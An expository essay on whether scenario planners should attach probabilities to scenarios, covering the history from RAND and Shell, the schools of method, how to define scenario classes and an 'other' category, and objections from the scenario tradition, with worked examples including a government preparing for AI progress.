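# Should scenarios carry probabilities? Plausibility and likelihood in planning, forecasting and arguments about AI

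## Scenarios, forecasts and the two traditions behind the dispute

Scenario planners prepare for an uncertain future by writing several accounts of how it might go and asking what they would do in each. Military planners took up the method in the 1950s, and companies, governments, and energy and climate researchers followed. Many scenario planners decline to say how probable each account is. Forecasters object, and so do decision theorists, whose standard method for choosing between actions needs a probability for every outcome. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, calls the disagreement a persistent controversy among practitioners. It persists partly because the two sides use the same few words differently.

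### Five terms

A scenario is a description of a way the future could go, usually one of a set. An example is "A rival canal opens, half the ships go elsewhere, and the port city turns its docks into housing." Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, collected more than 400 full and partial definitions and looked for what they share. In their synthesis, scenarios concern the future and the outside forces at work in it, take the form of a story, ought to be possible and plausible, and come in sets of meaningful alternatives. Likelihood is not on the list, but this is less telling than it looks because they drew mainly on the branch of the literature that avoids probabilities.

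A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. Someone who says "The canal will probably open by the end of 2029" commits to a probability above one half, even without giving a number. Peterson (2003), in *Scenario Planning*, defines a forecast as the best estimate from a particular method, model or person, and says most people understand that it may turn out wrong. He distinguishes it from a projection, which has the form "if this, then that" and may leave the probability of the "if" unspecified. Millett, however, is willing to call scenarios forecasts, provided that "forecast" covers any considered expectation about the future, and some of the dispute is about whether that usage is acceptable.

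A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects an event, given what they know. For example, a harbour master gives a probability of 0.65 to the canal opening by the end of 2029. Nobody can check her figure against a long run of similar canals, as a casino can check a roulette wheel, and another informed person may reasonably hold a different one. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed the theory of how such numbers could be tied to a person's choices and bets.

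The mode and the median are two ways to summarise a spread of possible dates as a single date. The mode is the most likely date, and the median is the date by which there is a 50% chance that the event has happened. For example, the harbour master gives the canal a 10% chance of opening in 2027, 30% in 2028, 25% in 2029, 15% in 2030, and 20% later or never. Her mode is 2028. Her median is 2029, because her probabilities add up to 40% by the end of 2028 and 65% by the end of 2029. She can call 2028 the most likely year and still think the canal probably won't be open by the end of that year.

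### RAND, General Electric and Shell

The planning sense of "scenario" goes back to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation under contract to the US Air Force. In the 1950s Kahn wrote out paths by which the United States and the Soviet Union might come to nuclear war, to persuade the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. The word came from film. According to a story that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked it because it emphasised storytelling over forecasting.

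In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn described a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation of interest. He answered the charge that such stories might be divorced from reality by saying that the analyst does not use them to predict. He thought plausibility was a great virtue in a scenario, but that an analyst who stuck to the most plausible or most probable course would go wrong, because history regularly produces events that observers would have found implausible beforehand and sometimes even afterwards. He therefore thought an unlikely scenario could be well worth writing. Later planners have not always kept this view of plausibility. Kahn did not object to forecasting as such. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which made enough forecasts about technology for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation,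 to assess them decades later.

Kahn left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. Millett writes that two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch/Shell, came there to ask whether the technique would work for business. Kahn's scenarios traced step-by-step paths from the present, but the two planners changed the technique to describe alternative end states and cared less about how the world would reach them. Wilson and Wack took different approaches to probabilities.

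Wilson's team finished first, with a 1971 report that set out four futures for the American consumer market up to 1980. The team assigned them intuitive probabilities, which were based on judgment rather than calculation. Millett, whose history rests partly on conversations with Wilson and with Shell's planners, does not give the figures.

Wack's team at Shell attached no probabilities to its scenarios. Wack, who had run planning for Shell's French company, and his colleague Edward Newland built up the practice that made corporate scenarios famous. Wack distrusted forecasts and wanted interpretative stories instead. He thought that giving a story a probability would turn it back into a forecast.

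Shell judged some of its scenarios more likely than others, as Wack (1985) shows in *Scenarios*, his own account of the work. In September 1972 his team presented six scenarios in two families. (Millett counts two futures, probably meaning the families.) In the A-family, which Wack calls "the most likely outcome", oil supply was disrupted around 1975. The world responded through private enterprise in one scenario, through government intervention in another, and not at all in the third, which led to an energy crisis. The B-family assumed that enough energy would somehow be found. His team wrote it largely to show managers who believed in business as usual what would have to happen for them to be right.

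One B scenario was called "three miracles" because it required three extremely unlikely things to happen at once. The first was success in exploration. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30% in each individual oil province, and thought success in all of them very unlikely. (Three independent finds at 30% each would have a joint chance of under 3%.) By the next year the team had dropped the B-family. It now regarded a rapid rise in oil prices as certain, with only the timing and size open. It kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Shell's planners published no probability for any scenario, but they ranked their scenarios and used probabilities to decide which ones to believe.

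Millett says that Wilson abandoned probabilities and adapted to Wack's approach, but does not say what persuaded him. According to the biographical note in *Teaching decision makers to learn from scenarios* (Wilson, 1992), Wilson joined the consulting organisation SRI International in 1980 after 25 years at General Electric. He went on to advise companies including Shell. Peter Schwartz, who had worked at both SRI and Shell, founded the Global Business Network with colleagues in 1988, and his book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) taught a generation of practitioners to develop scenarios without probabilities.

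### The schools, and which of them use numbers

Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, sort the field into three schools. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, distinguishes them by the standard each applies: plausibility for intuitive logics, preference for the French school *la prospective*, and probability for a group of methods called probabilistic modified trends.

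Intuitive logics, the scenario method that passed from Shell through SRI to the Global Business Network, is the default today. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, illustrate it with an invented mining company that sells rare-earth metals to battery makers and wants to know what it will be worth in five years. The planning team lists the forces that could affect this, groups them by cause and effect, and picks the two groups that matter most and are most uncertain, say annual sales of electric cars and the interest rate. It then sets two extreme but plausible values for each, such as sales of 20 million or 100 million cars and an interest rate of −2% or 15%. Crossing the two pairs gives a grid of four cells, and the team writes a story for each.

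This procedure assigns no probabilities, but the team makes judgements close to probability twice, when it decides what is too extreme to be plausible and when it ranks the forces by how uncertain they are. Shell's French company had already tried such a grid in 1970, crossing large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged oil regime. Wack judged that simply combining obvious uncertainties in this way did little to help anyone decide.

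*La prospective* began in 1957, when Gaston Berger founded a centre for the study of the future in Paris. Its early members worked on French national planning and asked which future the country should want and how to bring it about, so they cared less about how likely a scenario was than how desirable it was. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) describes how Michel Godet, the school's best-known recent figure, later developed tools that collect experts' judgements and use them to assign probabilities to scenarios.

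The probabilistic methods, like Kahn's stories, come from RAND. Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis there, in which experts give each of many events a starting probability and a calculation then adjusts each one for the influence of the others. An early application was a 1966 study for Kaiser Aluminium. Gordon later founded a consultancy, the Futures Group. One of its officers, a Mr Becker, told a 1978 meeting of the Society of Actuaries that there are no facts about the future, and that his field's contribution was to replace vague and often inconsistent impressions with well-considered probabilities. Wack started from the same premise but concluded that planners should leave probabilities out. Millett belongs to Becker's camp and ran scenario software of this kind at the Battelle Memorial Institute, which may affect how he reports the other camp's views.

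### Three positions that sound alike

Planners who publish scenarios without numerical probabilities may mean any of three things, and the literature often fails to distinguish them. Millett's list of traditional objections to probabilities includes the advice that all scenarios "should be considered equally likely", which itself assigns them probabilities.

"The scenarios are equally likely" is a claim about the world. If four scenarios cover every way things could go, each gets a probability of 0.25, and someone who means it should think odds of three to one against any of them a fair bet. A planner whose "optimistic" scenario came true in 70 exercises out of 100 would have been wrong to weight the four equally. Oddly, the claim also implies that splitting one scenario into two lowers the probability of all the others. Most planners who use the phrase probably mean only that a company should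 spend as much effort preparing for one scenario as for the next. Someone can follow that advice while believing that one scenario is far likelier than the rest.

Planners who say of their scenarios "We do not say how likely they are" have made a decision about what to publish. They may have a firm view and keep it out of the document, or they may never have discussed the question. Wack's practice in 1972 was close to this, except that he freely ranked likelihoods in words. Because these planners publish no claim about likelihood, evidence about which scenario comes true cannot refute one. Readers have to estimate the likelihoods themselves or do without them.

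The view that probability does not apply to scenarios is itself a claim about probability. Derbyshire and colleagues quote John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability about matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead: "We simply do not know." They also report Shell's more specific objection that probabilities presuppose a complete list of outcomes, which nobody has for the distant future. Someone who holds this position has no probability to withhold, so if offered the bet at three to one, she will say that she has no basis for calling the odds good or bad.

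Saying "equally likely" when one means "no idea" hides a real difference. Derbyshire and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, in which Miss Julie can bet on two tennis matches. She knows the players in the first very well and judges them evenly matched, but she has never heard of the players in the second. She might give a probability of 50% for both matches, yet many people in her place would bet only on the first. A defender of subjective probability can reply that her two estimates will change by different amounts as she learns more. A good report on one of the unknown players should change her estimate a lot, while one more fact about the familiar pair should barely change it. The two traditions disagree about whether this reply is enough.

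### A decision to try them on

The positions have different consequences once somebody has to act. Suppose a government must decide now how much to prepare for fast progress in artificial intelligence, and it has three scenarios: slow, middle and fast progress. It can wait, prepare modestly or prepare heavily. The invented figures below are total losses in billions, counting both spending on preparation and the damage the government still suffers.

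| | Slow progress | Middle progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Modest preparation | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Heavy preparation | 15 | 18 | 30 |

The government chooses a row before it learns which column applies. An adviser who thinks the scenarios are equally likely would write one third above each column. An adviser who prefers not to state probabilities would leave the spaces blank, whatever she privately believed. An adviser who thinks probability does not apply to the scenarios would say there is nothing to write there.

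## What event a scenario's probability refers to

A probability must refer to an event, something that will turn out either to have happened or not. Planners usually write scenarios as titled stories, without defining such an event. Suppose the adviser who favours equal weights assigns one third to the government's "Fast progress" scenario, and a colleague assigns one fifth. Nobody can tell whether they disagree, because "fast" hasn't been defined yet, and one may be considering the next six years and the other only the next four.

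### The probability of a story as written

On the most literal reading, the event is that everything in the story happens. Its probability is the probability of the first detail, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. If a story has ten details and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of about 11%. With twenty such details, the probability is about 1%, and even with twenty details at 95% each, it is only about 36%. The details need not be independent, because each percentage already takes the earlier events into account. Adding a detail can never raise the story's probability.

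Most published scenarios contain more than twenty details, some of them numbers. An energy scenario typically gives the electricity price for every year it covers. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Scenario Culture* that the real price is very unlikely to follow any such path exactly, so putting a probability on one is difficult and arguably meaningless. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a workshop background note from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, makes a stricter, mathematical version of the point. A scenario that gives values for several quantities over time is a line through a space with one dimension for each quantity. If a quantity can vary continuously, the chance that it takes any one exact value is zero. The chance of any one exact line is also zero, but a region of the space can have a probability above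 zero.

A planner who puts 25% on a detailed scenario must mean there is a 25% chance that something like it will happen, not that every detail will come true. That figure depends on how similar an outcome must be to count.

### Drawing the boundaries

Risk analysts met this problem when they tried to quantify the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and the damage it would do. They add that each scenario is really a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, with slightly different damage from each. Similarly, a scenario class is all the futures that resemble a scenario closely enough to count as it coming true, and the probability refers to the whole class.

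To turn a story into a class, a planner has to decide which details matter. In the story of the port and the rival canal, a shipping company would probably drop the new housing on the docks, while the city council would keep it. Each detail the planner keeps then needs a date and a threshold, such as "the port handles at least 40% fewer ships in 2035 than in 2025". Two people who disagree about everything else should be able to agree in 2035 on whether that happened. The more details the planner keeps, the smaller the class and the lower its probability.

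The classes must not overlap. Kaplan and Garrick ask for this so that no event appears in more than one category, but it is easy to get wrong. Wheatcroft and colleagues, writing before Britain had settled its future relationship with the European Union, suggest scenarios in which Britain stays in the single market, negotiates a new customs union, or holds a second referendum and votes to remain. If Britain voted to remain, it would also stay in the single market, so someone who honestly estimated the probability of each scenario could end up with a total above 100%. Adding "after leaving the EU" to the first two descriptions would remove that overlap, but the planner would still need a rule for the case where Britain left, stayed in the single market and also joined a customs union.

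Moving a boundary can change a scenario's probability even if its text stays the same. Suppose that in the government's fast-progress story, AI systems can do most office work by 2029. The adviser gives a 20% chance that this happens by the end of 2030, 10% in 2031 or 2032, 40% between 2033 and 2040, and 30% later or never. (These figures are invented.) If she ends the "fast" class in 2030, its probability is 20%, and if she ends it in 2032, its probability is 30%.

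| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" ends in 2030 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| "Fast" ends in 2032 | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The story is still dated 2029 and the adviser has no new information, but the probability of "fast progress" has risen by half.

Moving the boundary does no harm if she adjusts the losses too. In the government's table, waiting costs 20 billion under middle progress and 100 billion under fast progress. Suppose the 20 billion is an average of 40 billion if the date falls in 2031 or 2032 and 15 billion if it falls later. With the first boundary, the expected loss from waiting (each loss times its probability, added up) is 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 100, or 30 billion. With the second, which counts 2031 and 2032 as fast, the average loss is 15 billion in the middle class and 80 billion in the fast class, and the expected loss is again 30 billion. If she moves the boundary but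 keeps the old losses, she gets 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 100, or 38 billion. The extra 8 billion comes only from the changed definition of fast progress.

Scenarios built on a grid are especially prone to this mistake. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde invented a mining company that crossed electric car sales of 20 million or 100 million with interest rates of −2% or 15%. If each of the four stories describes a single point, together they leave out nearly every possible future, including the unremarkable one with 60 million cars and a rate of 5%. The company could instead draw lines at 60 million cars and 6.5%, so that every possible future falls into one of four classes. Each story would then sit at the far corner of its class. The company would probably be worth much less at 15% interest and 20 million cars than in a typical future from the same class, so it would be wrong to multiply the probability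 of the class by the company's value in the story.

### The remainder

Classes defined by thresholds on a single quantity cover every case, since every date is early, middling, or late-to-never. But they can group very different futures together. AI progress could be slow because research stalls or because a war destroys the chip factories, and it is reasonable to say that waiting does no harm only in the first case. Classes that depend on several features at once are more specific but usually fail to cover everything. The port's planners might have one class in which the canal takes the trade, one in which it opens but doesn't take the trade, and one in which it never opens, all assuming that the harbour stays usable. A future in which an earthquake wrecks the harbour would fall outside all three. The remainder is the share of probability that planners keep for such futures.

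Kaplan and Garrick introduced a category of this kind in reply to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 assessment of accident risks at nuclear plants. The critics argued that the results could not be trusted, however careful the analysis, because the list of possible accidents is infinite and any analysis is finite. Shell's objection that nobody has a complete list of futures is similar. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point but denied that it was a reason not to build reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. This reply is good only if the gaps in the two analyses are of similar size, and an old and familiar technology may well have fewer surprises left than a new one.

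Kaplan and Garrick also added a category to the list, "other", which by definition contains every scenario the analysts have not listed. This makes the list logically complete and turns the critics' worry into the question of how probable "other" is. They thought that analysts could answer it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. They pointed out that analysts always have one piece of evidence, that no unlisted accident has happened yet, since any that had would be on the list.

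This evidence is useful but often limited. Suppose that a group of plants has run for a combined 1,000 years without an unlisted accident. If such accidents happened once every 100 years of operation, the chance of this record would be about 1 in 20,000, so analysts can dismiss that rate. If they happened once every 10,000 years, the chance would be 90%, and if once every 100,000 years, 99%. The record therefore barely distinguishes the last two rates, though one is ten times the other. An analyst who starts out thinking them equally likely ends up at 48% for the higher rate, and one who starts at 90% ends up at 89%.

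Planners who write scenarios about a port or about AI don't even have 1,000 years of operation to draw on. The best substitute may be the record of how often people's ranges have missed. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's note reproduces a summary of laboratory studies in which people gave ranges for quantities such as the length of the Panama Canal. The ranges were supposed to be wide enough that the truth would fall outside them 2% of the time, but it did so between 5% and 50% of the time. The note also reviews forecasts, made between 1960 and 1980, of US energy use in 2000, and even those with fairly wide bands missed the actual figure. These findings suggest that planners should leave more probability for futures outside their scenarios than they instinctively would, though neither finding supports a particular number. Some planners seem to leave none. Wheatcroft and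 colleagues quote a manager at National Grid, the British energy network company, who said in 2014 that its scenarios "collectively define an envelope within which the true future lies".

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) make a different complaint about the "other" category in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. They argue that people who admit there are outcomes they haven't thought of will still be surprised by them, and that a risk assessment should move as many possibilities as it can out of "other" and onto the list. This seems right, and Kaplan and Garrick's method has a related gap. They explain how to estimate the frequency of the "other" category but not the damage it would do, so the government's table would gain a fourth column with a probability at the top and no losses under it. The column would still be useful, because if it had 15% at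 the top, ministers would know that the rest of the table left out about one case in seven. It would also help planners add scenarios. They should normally take a new scenario's probability out of "other" and leave the remaining classes unchanged, unless discovering it makes them think they had been missing more than they supposed.

### Sample points and regions

A scenario can be a sample from a range of futures or a label for part of that range, and its probability means something different in each case.

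Webster, Babiker and colleagues (2002), in *Uncertainty in emissions projections for climate models*, produced scenarios of the first kind. They gave probability distributions to eight independent sets of uncertain inputs, including economic growth and methane from farming, and ran 10,000 random draws through a simplified version of an economic model. Each draw produced a set of emissions up to 2100. A single draw has almost no chance of coming true, but the share of draws with emissions between two given values estimates the probability that emissions will end up there. Many climate models are too slow to run on hundreds of scenarios, so the team also constructed a few to represent the range, including an upper and a lower "95%" scenario. The 95% is the probability that emissions fall between the two, not the probability of either one. A scenario's place in the range also depends on the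 quantity, so one that is extreme for carbon dioxide may be ordinary for methane.

"High electricity prices", by contrast, refers to a range of possible price paths, and any story that goes with it is an illustration. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest using levels such as high, medium and low to avoid the problem of exact price paths, but they point out that a model needs actual prices. Somebody has to choose those prices, and the probability of the range does not apply to them.

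Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and David Keith used the distinction against conventional energy scenarios in a 2008 article. Morgan later summarised their argument in a talk, *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*. The first of its two parts is mathematical: a region has a probability, but a line does not. According to the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's note, this is the one strictly correct argument against putting probabilities on the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2000. As far as the note's writers knew, the people who developed those scenarios never used it. It would not have justified leaving out probabilities for long, because planners can replace the lines with regions. A diagram in another of Morgan's talks, *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy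 System*, divides the possible values of two quantities at a future date into twenty cells and gives each cell its own probability.

The second part of the argument is that people tend to judge how probable something is by how easily they can imagine it, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Detail makes a story easier to imagine, so each added detail tends to make the story seem more probable even though it makes it less so. Morgan and Keith thought that this also leads people to overlook other routes to the same outcome. Oil could become very expensive because of a war, a surge in demand or years of low investment, and the probability of expensive oil has to include all of these. A reader absorbed in a vivid story about the war may forget the other two. They concluded that sets of detailed stories tend to make people overconfident about the range of possible futures, which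 is the opposite of what planners intend. Their evidence, general research on judgment and the poor record of energy projections, makes the conclusion reasonable but doesn't directly test how scenario sets affect the people who use them.

They proposed that analysts start from the quantity they care about, list every development that could make it high and every one that could make it low, and then repeatedly criticize both lists. This produces a range with many ways to reach each end, so analysts don't have to choose one to write up.

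### What the detail is for

People who like detailed stories reply that the detail was never meant to make the story probable. Wheatcroft and colleagues value it for keeping a scenario's assumptions consistent with each other. In their example, a local authority is considering a district heating scheme, which would pipe heat from a central source to many buildings, and a green-minded party may win the next election. A green government would probably raise carbon taxes and renewable subsidies together. An analyst who varied the two separately could easily miss that, but someone writing the story of the election would probably notice. Webster and colleagues prefer probabilities, but they agree that stories let people explore how particular assumptions lead to different or similar outcomes. They add that experts with very different views of the world can compare their scenarios without agreeing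 on likelihoods.

These are good reasons to write a detailed story even if it is unlikely. A consistent path to an outcome shows that there is at least one way to get there, but not how many other ways there are or what their combined probability is.

W. Larry Gregory, an advocate of scenarios whom Morgan quotes, defends them on other grounds. He writes that practitioners can use scenarios to raise people's expectation that an event will happen, which helps win acceptance for a forecast, or to lower existing expectations. He adds that scenarios can make clients more committed to the actions described in them. Morgan calls this very troubling and almost certainly true. If a writer can choose whether a story raises or lowers a client's expectations, how convincing the client finds the story is poor evidence of how probable it is.

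## Why scenario planners refuse probabilities

Planners who refuse to give scenarios probabilities think that managers misuse the numbers, that nobody can list every future or check a long-range estimate, that the people who read scenarios influence which one happens, and that teams rarely agree on a figure. Vagueness alone would be a poor reason to refuse, because planners can specify which outcomes count as a given scenario.

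### Managers and the likeliest scenario

In the first of his two 1985 articles, Wack concedes that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, because the world usually changes little from one year to the next. He thinks this makes them dangerous, because managers come to rely on them and they fail at the turning points, when a whole strategy can become obsolete. He cites Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who followed the best-known forecasters of the American economy from 1970. They did well for more than half the period but made large errors on four occasions, around recessions, a recovery and a jump in inflation. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was 2.1% growth in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

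Shell took up scenarios to replace reliance on a single forecast, and planners in Wack's tradition expect probabilities to bring it back. They argue that managers who hear that three scenarios have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% will prepare for the first and forget the others. Millett lists this among the traditional objections, which he draws partly from Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View*. The objectors also argue that the least likely scenario sometimes deserves the most attention. Napier Collyns, who worked on Shell's scenarios, remembered Wack calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

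The approach taught at Oxford by Rafael Ramírez and Angela Wilkinson also excludes some sets of scenarios that have no probabilities attached. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017) call "best-case" and "worst-case" stories "disguised forecasts" rather than true scenarios, presumably because readers assume the expected outcome lies somewhere in between.

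Shell's experience supports this picture of managers only in part. In 1972 Wack's team told them which family of scenarios it thought most likely, and no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on it. The rest kept their existing forecast, in which demand for oil went on growing, instead of adopting the likeliest scenario. Wack concluded that he had to change how managers saw the world, and in 1973 he pressed a single conclusion on them, that a disruption was certain. His second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, opens with a futurist's set of six scenarios that he found beautifully written but "impenetrable". He thought it would leave managers at a loss. By this standard a set of scenarios fails if managers cannot use it, however well it covers the possibilities.

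The best reply to the worry about the likeliest scenario is that decision theory never recommends planning for that scenario alone. Suppose the government in the AI example gives slow progress 60%, middle progress 25% and fast progress 15%. Waiting is the best response to slow progress, but it has the highest expected loss, at 20 billion, compared with 18 billion for heavy preparation and 15 billion for modest preparation. A minister could use the probabilities to calculate these losses and see that preparing only for slow progress would be a mistake.

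According to Schwartz, Shell's planners in the 1980s considered the possibility that the Soviet Union would collapse and that European countries might then lift their limits on Soviet energy, which would lower prices. They did not rate this as highly likely, but Shell invested in fewer wells and spent more on cheaper extraction so that its wells would still be profitable if prices fell.

A planner can answer that hurried managers do not multiply probabilities by losses. Experiments can test this claim, and Millett doubts that withholding the numbers helps, since managers then favour the scenarios they find most interesting. Even if the claim is true, it is a reason not to publish probabilities or the words "most likely", which Wack used, but it gives planners no reason to avoid forming probabilities for themselves.

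### A list that is never complete

Shell's planners objected that assigning probabilities requires a complete list of possible outcomes, which nobody has for the distant future. Derbyshire and colleagues take this account from Michael Jefferson, a former Shell economist, and agree with the objection.

Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, use an illustration from the writer Nassim Taleb to explain why the gaps are not just carelessness. To make a complete list, a forecaster at a medieval university would have had to think of electricity, the aeroplane, the atomic bomb and the internet. Anyone who understood a future invention well enough to list it could start building it straight away. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, makes the general point that a risk analysis can draw only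 on the knowledge available when someone carries it out, and not on relevant knowledge that emerges later.

In a stronger version of this argument, Derbyshire and colleagues suspect that the world itself is open, because people are free to innovate or change their behaviour on a whim. If so, even an analyst who knew everything about the present could not list every possible outcome. This idea comes from the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* argues that Shackle's theory of potential surprise justifies using plausibility instead of probability.

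Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category completes the list on paper, but planners can object that its probability is a guess. The guess matters less than it seems to, because changing it need not change the relative probabilities of the listed scenarios. Suppose the government's adviser gives 45% to slow progress, 30% to middle, 15% to fast and 10% to futures she has not thought of, then raises the last figure to 40%. If she has no reason to think the unlisted futures come at the expense of one scenario in particular, she reduces the others in proportion, to 30%, 20% and 10%. She still thinks slow progress is three times as likely as fast. Which option does best across the listed scenarios depends only on these ratios, so that comparison is unchanged. How well each option would do in an unlisted future remains unknown.

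An unweighted set of scenarios has the same gap, because a company that tests its strategy against four scenarios learns nothing about a fifth. Wright and Goodwin ask how a team whose scenarios run from −1% to 4% economic growth can know that it has covered the range. One of them ran regular exercises with a British defence company, whose employees sometimes proposed meteor strikes and invasions by extraterrestrials. The standard method excludes a large meteor because no chain of causes leads to it from present events. That rule keeps the stories coherent, but it doesn't make a meteor strike any less likely.

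### Estimates that nobody can check

In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright argue that for unique, rare or unprecedented events, forecasters either cannot produce well-calibrated probabilities or cannot find out whether they have. A forecaster is well calibrated if things happen as often as she says they will. For example, it rains on 10% of the days for which she gave a 10% chance of rain. Goodwin and Wright accept that decision theory works well with such probabilities, however uncertain the outcome. In the UK's national lottery, nobody could foresee the result, but anyone could give a perfectly calibrated probability for each of the 13,983,816 sets of numbers that players could choose.

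Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they soon see whether each forecast was right. Rolls-Royce's scenario team, which met in 2016 to write about 2040, would have to wait 24 years to see one outcome. Suppose a planner gives twenty unrelated scenarios a 10% chance each over her career, when the right figure is 20%. There is about a one in five chance that two or fewer will come true, and her record would then not show that her figures were half what they should have been.

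The available evidence on human judgment gives planners some reason to distrust probability estimates. Wright and Goodwin cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 experts on the politics and economies of about 60 countries. The experts usually did no better than simple statistical models, and they were good at explaining away their errors. Goodwin and Wright cite a study of entrepreneurs in which more than 80% put their chances of success at 70% or better, although as few as 33% of new businesses survive.

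Wack noticed a similar contrast inside Shell. The top managers who could do nothing with his first set of scenarios were used to deciding whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration without knowing what they would find. But for drilling they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock formations and ways to spread the risk, none of which they had for the scenarios. Wack responded by studying the oil producers, consumers and companies one by one until some of the uncertainty disappeared. Kees van der Heijden, another former Shell planner, and his colleagues developed the version of intuitive logics that Wright and Goodwin describe. Planners who use it also look for causes, and are never asked for a probability.

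The Oxford planners Ramírez and colleagues object more strongly, writing that in turbulent conditions it is "impossible to assign precise probabilities to possible scenarios". They argue that probability concerns deviations from a path that past facts have established, and that in turbulence those facts are irrelevant or missing. This is true of probabilities based on frequencies, but the harbour master's 0.65 for the rival canal was a judgement. Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, argues that subjective probability is less distinct from the frequency-based kind than its supporters imply and so suffers from similar problems. He is right about at least two of them. Andrey Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms of probability require a complete set of outcomes whether the probabilities are counted or judged, and events given a 10% probability should happen about one time in ten in either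 case. But Derbyshire does not reject probability altogether, and he sets out criteria for its appropriate use.

Tetlock's study also supports the case for probabilities, because he could show that the experts did badly only by scoring a large number of their predictions about one-off events. Forecasters can check their own judgment the same way on questions that resolve within a few years, though a good record on those may not carry over to forecasts about 2040.

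Goodwin and Wright conclude that every method they reviewed, including scenario planning, is a problematic guide to rare events. They want organisations to protect themselves against bad surprises while staying able to profit from good ones. For example, a firm should see its business as face-to-face communication, so that it can move from flights to video calls. Wright and Goodwin admit that no organisation can prepare for everything, and suggest that planners brainstorm possible surprises and then filter them by "perceived likelihood and impact", though nobody can check those likelihoods either.

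### Futures that readers can change

People who read scenarios may act on them and change what happens, whereas a probability for tomorrow's weather does not affect the weather. Wright and Goodwin give the example of a forecast that a party will win an election, which may turn out wrong because it changes how people vote.

After the 1972 presentation, Shell warned the governments of the main oil-consuming countries about the coming disruption and showed them what it would do to their inflation and balance of payments. One of Shell's scenarios assumed that those governments would have the foresight to cut oil consumption immediately. The planners included it although they could not rationally justify it. The scenario's probability depended partly on whether Shell's warnings worked. By 1973 the planners had concluded from these talks that governments would react only after the disruption occurred.

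A forecaster can handle most cases of this kind with a separate probability for each action. The port's planners can estimate the chance that half the ships leave if the port keeps its fees, and the chance if it cuts them. These two figures are more useful than a single one because the difference between them is the estimated effect of a cut.

Assigning a probability is harder when people react to the published figure. Suppose a party has a 90% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, and every two points in the published figure lower that chance by one point because supporters stay at home. If the forecaster publishes 90%, the true chance falls to 45%. If she publishes 60%, it falls to 60%, and her forecast is correct. A correct figure exists in this simple case, but she can find it only if she knows how voters will respond. Nobody knows how people will respond to a set of scenarios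 about the next thirty years.

How much this matters depends on who is reading. The Oxford approach separates a company's immediate business environment, which includes its suppliers and customers, from the wider context that it cannot influence. Its scenarios describe the wider context. In one Rolls-Royce scenario, India and China use technology to rival the United States. Rolls-Royce's choices will hardly affect whether that happens, so its planners could estimate the chance without worrying about their own reaction. A government planning for its own country, or an international body writing for all governments at once, has much more reason to worry.

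### What a team can agree on

Planners also object that probabilities can divide the group writing the scenarios. Its members often have to carry out the resulting strategy, and the work is meant to bring them together. According to Millett's summary of the tradition, teams have found that they can agree on which scenarios are plausible but seldom on how probable they are. One of his sources is Arie de Geus, who headed planning at Shell and treated it as a form of learning. Millett and the planners he summarises offer only their experience as evidence, though the claim is believable.

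Scenario planning at Rolls-Royce produced the kind of agreement they have in mind. About 25 managers from different parts of the company researched topics such as migration and counterfeit parts, then met for three days and worked in four subgroups. They started with twelve scenarios and reduced them to three over several rounds. Senior management endorsed these as a basis for the 2016 strategy. From then on, management rejected any investment proposal that did not explain how each scenario would affect it and what the company should do in response. Ramírez and colleagues mention no argument about percentages, and such an argument might well have taken up all three days.

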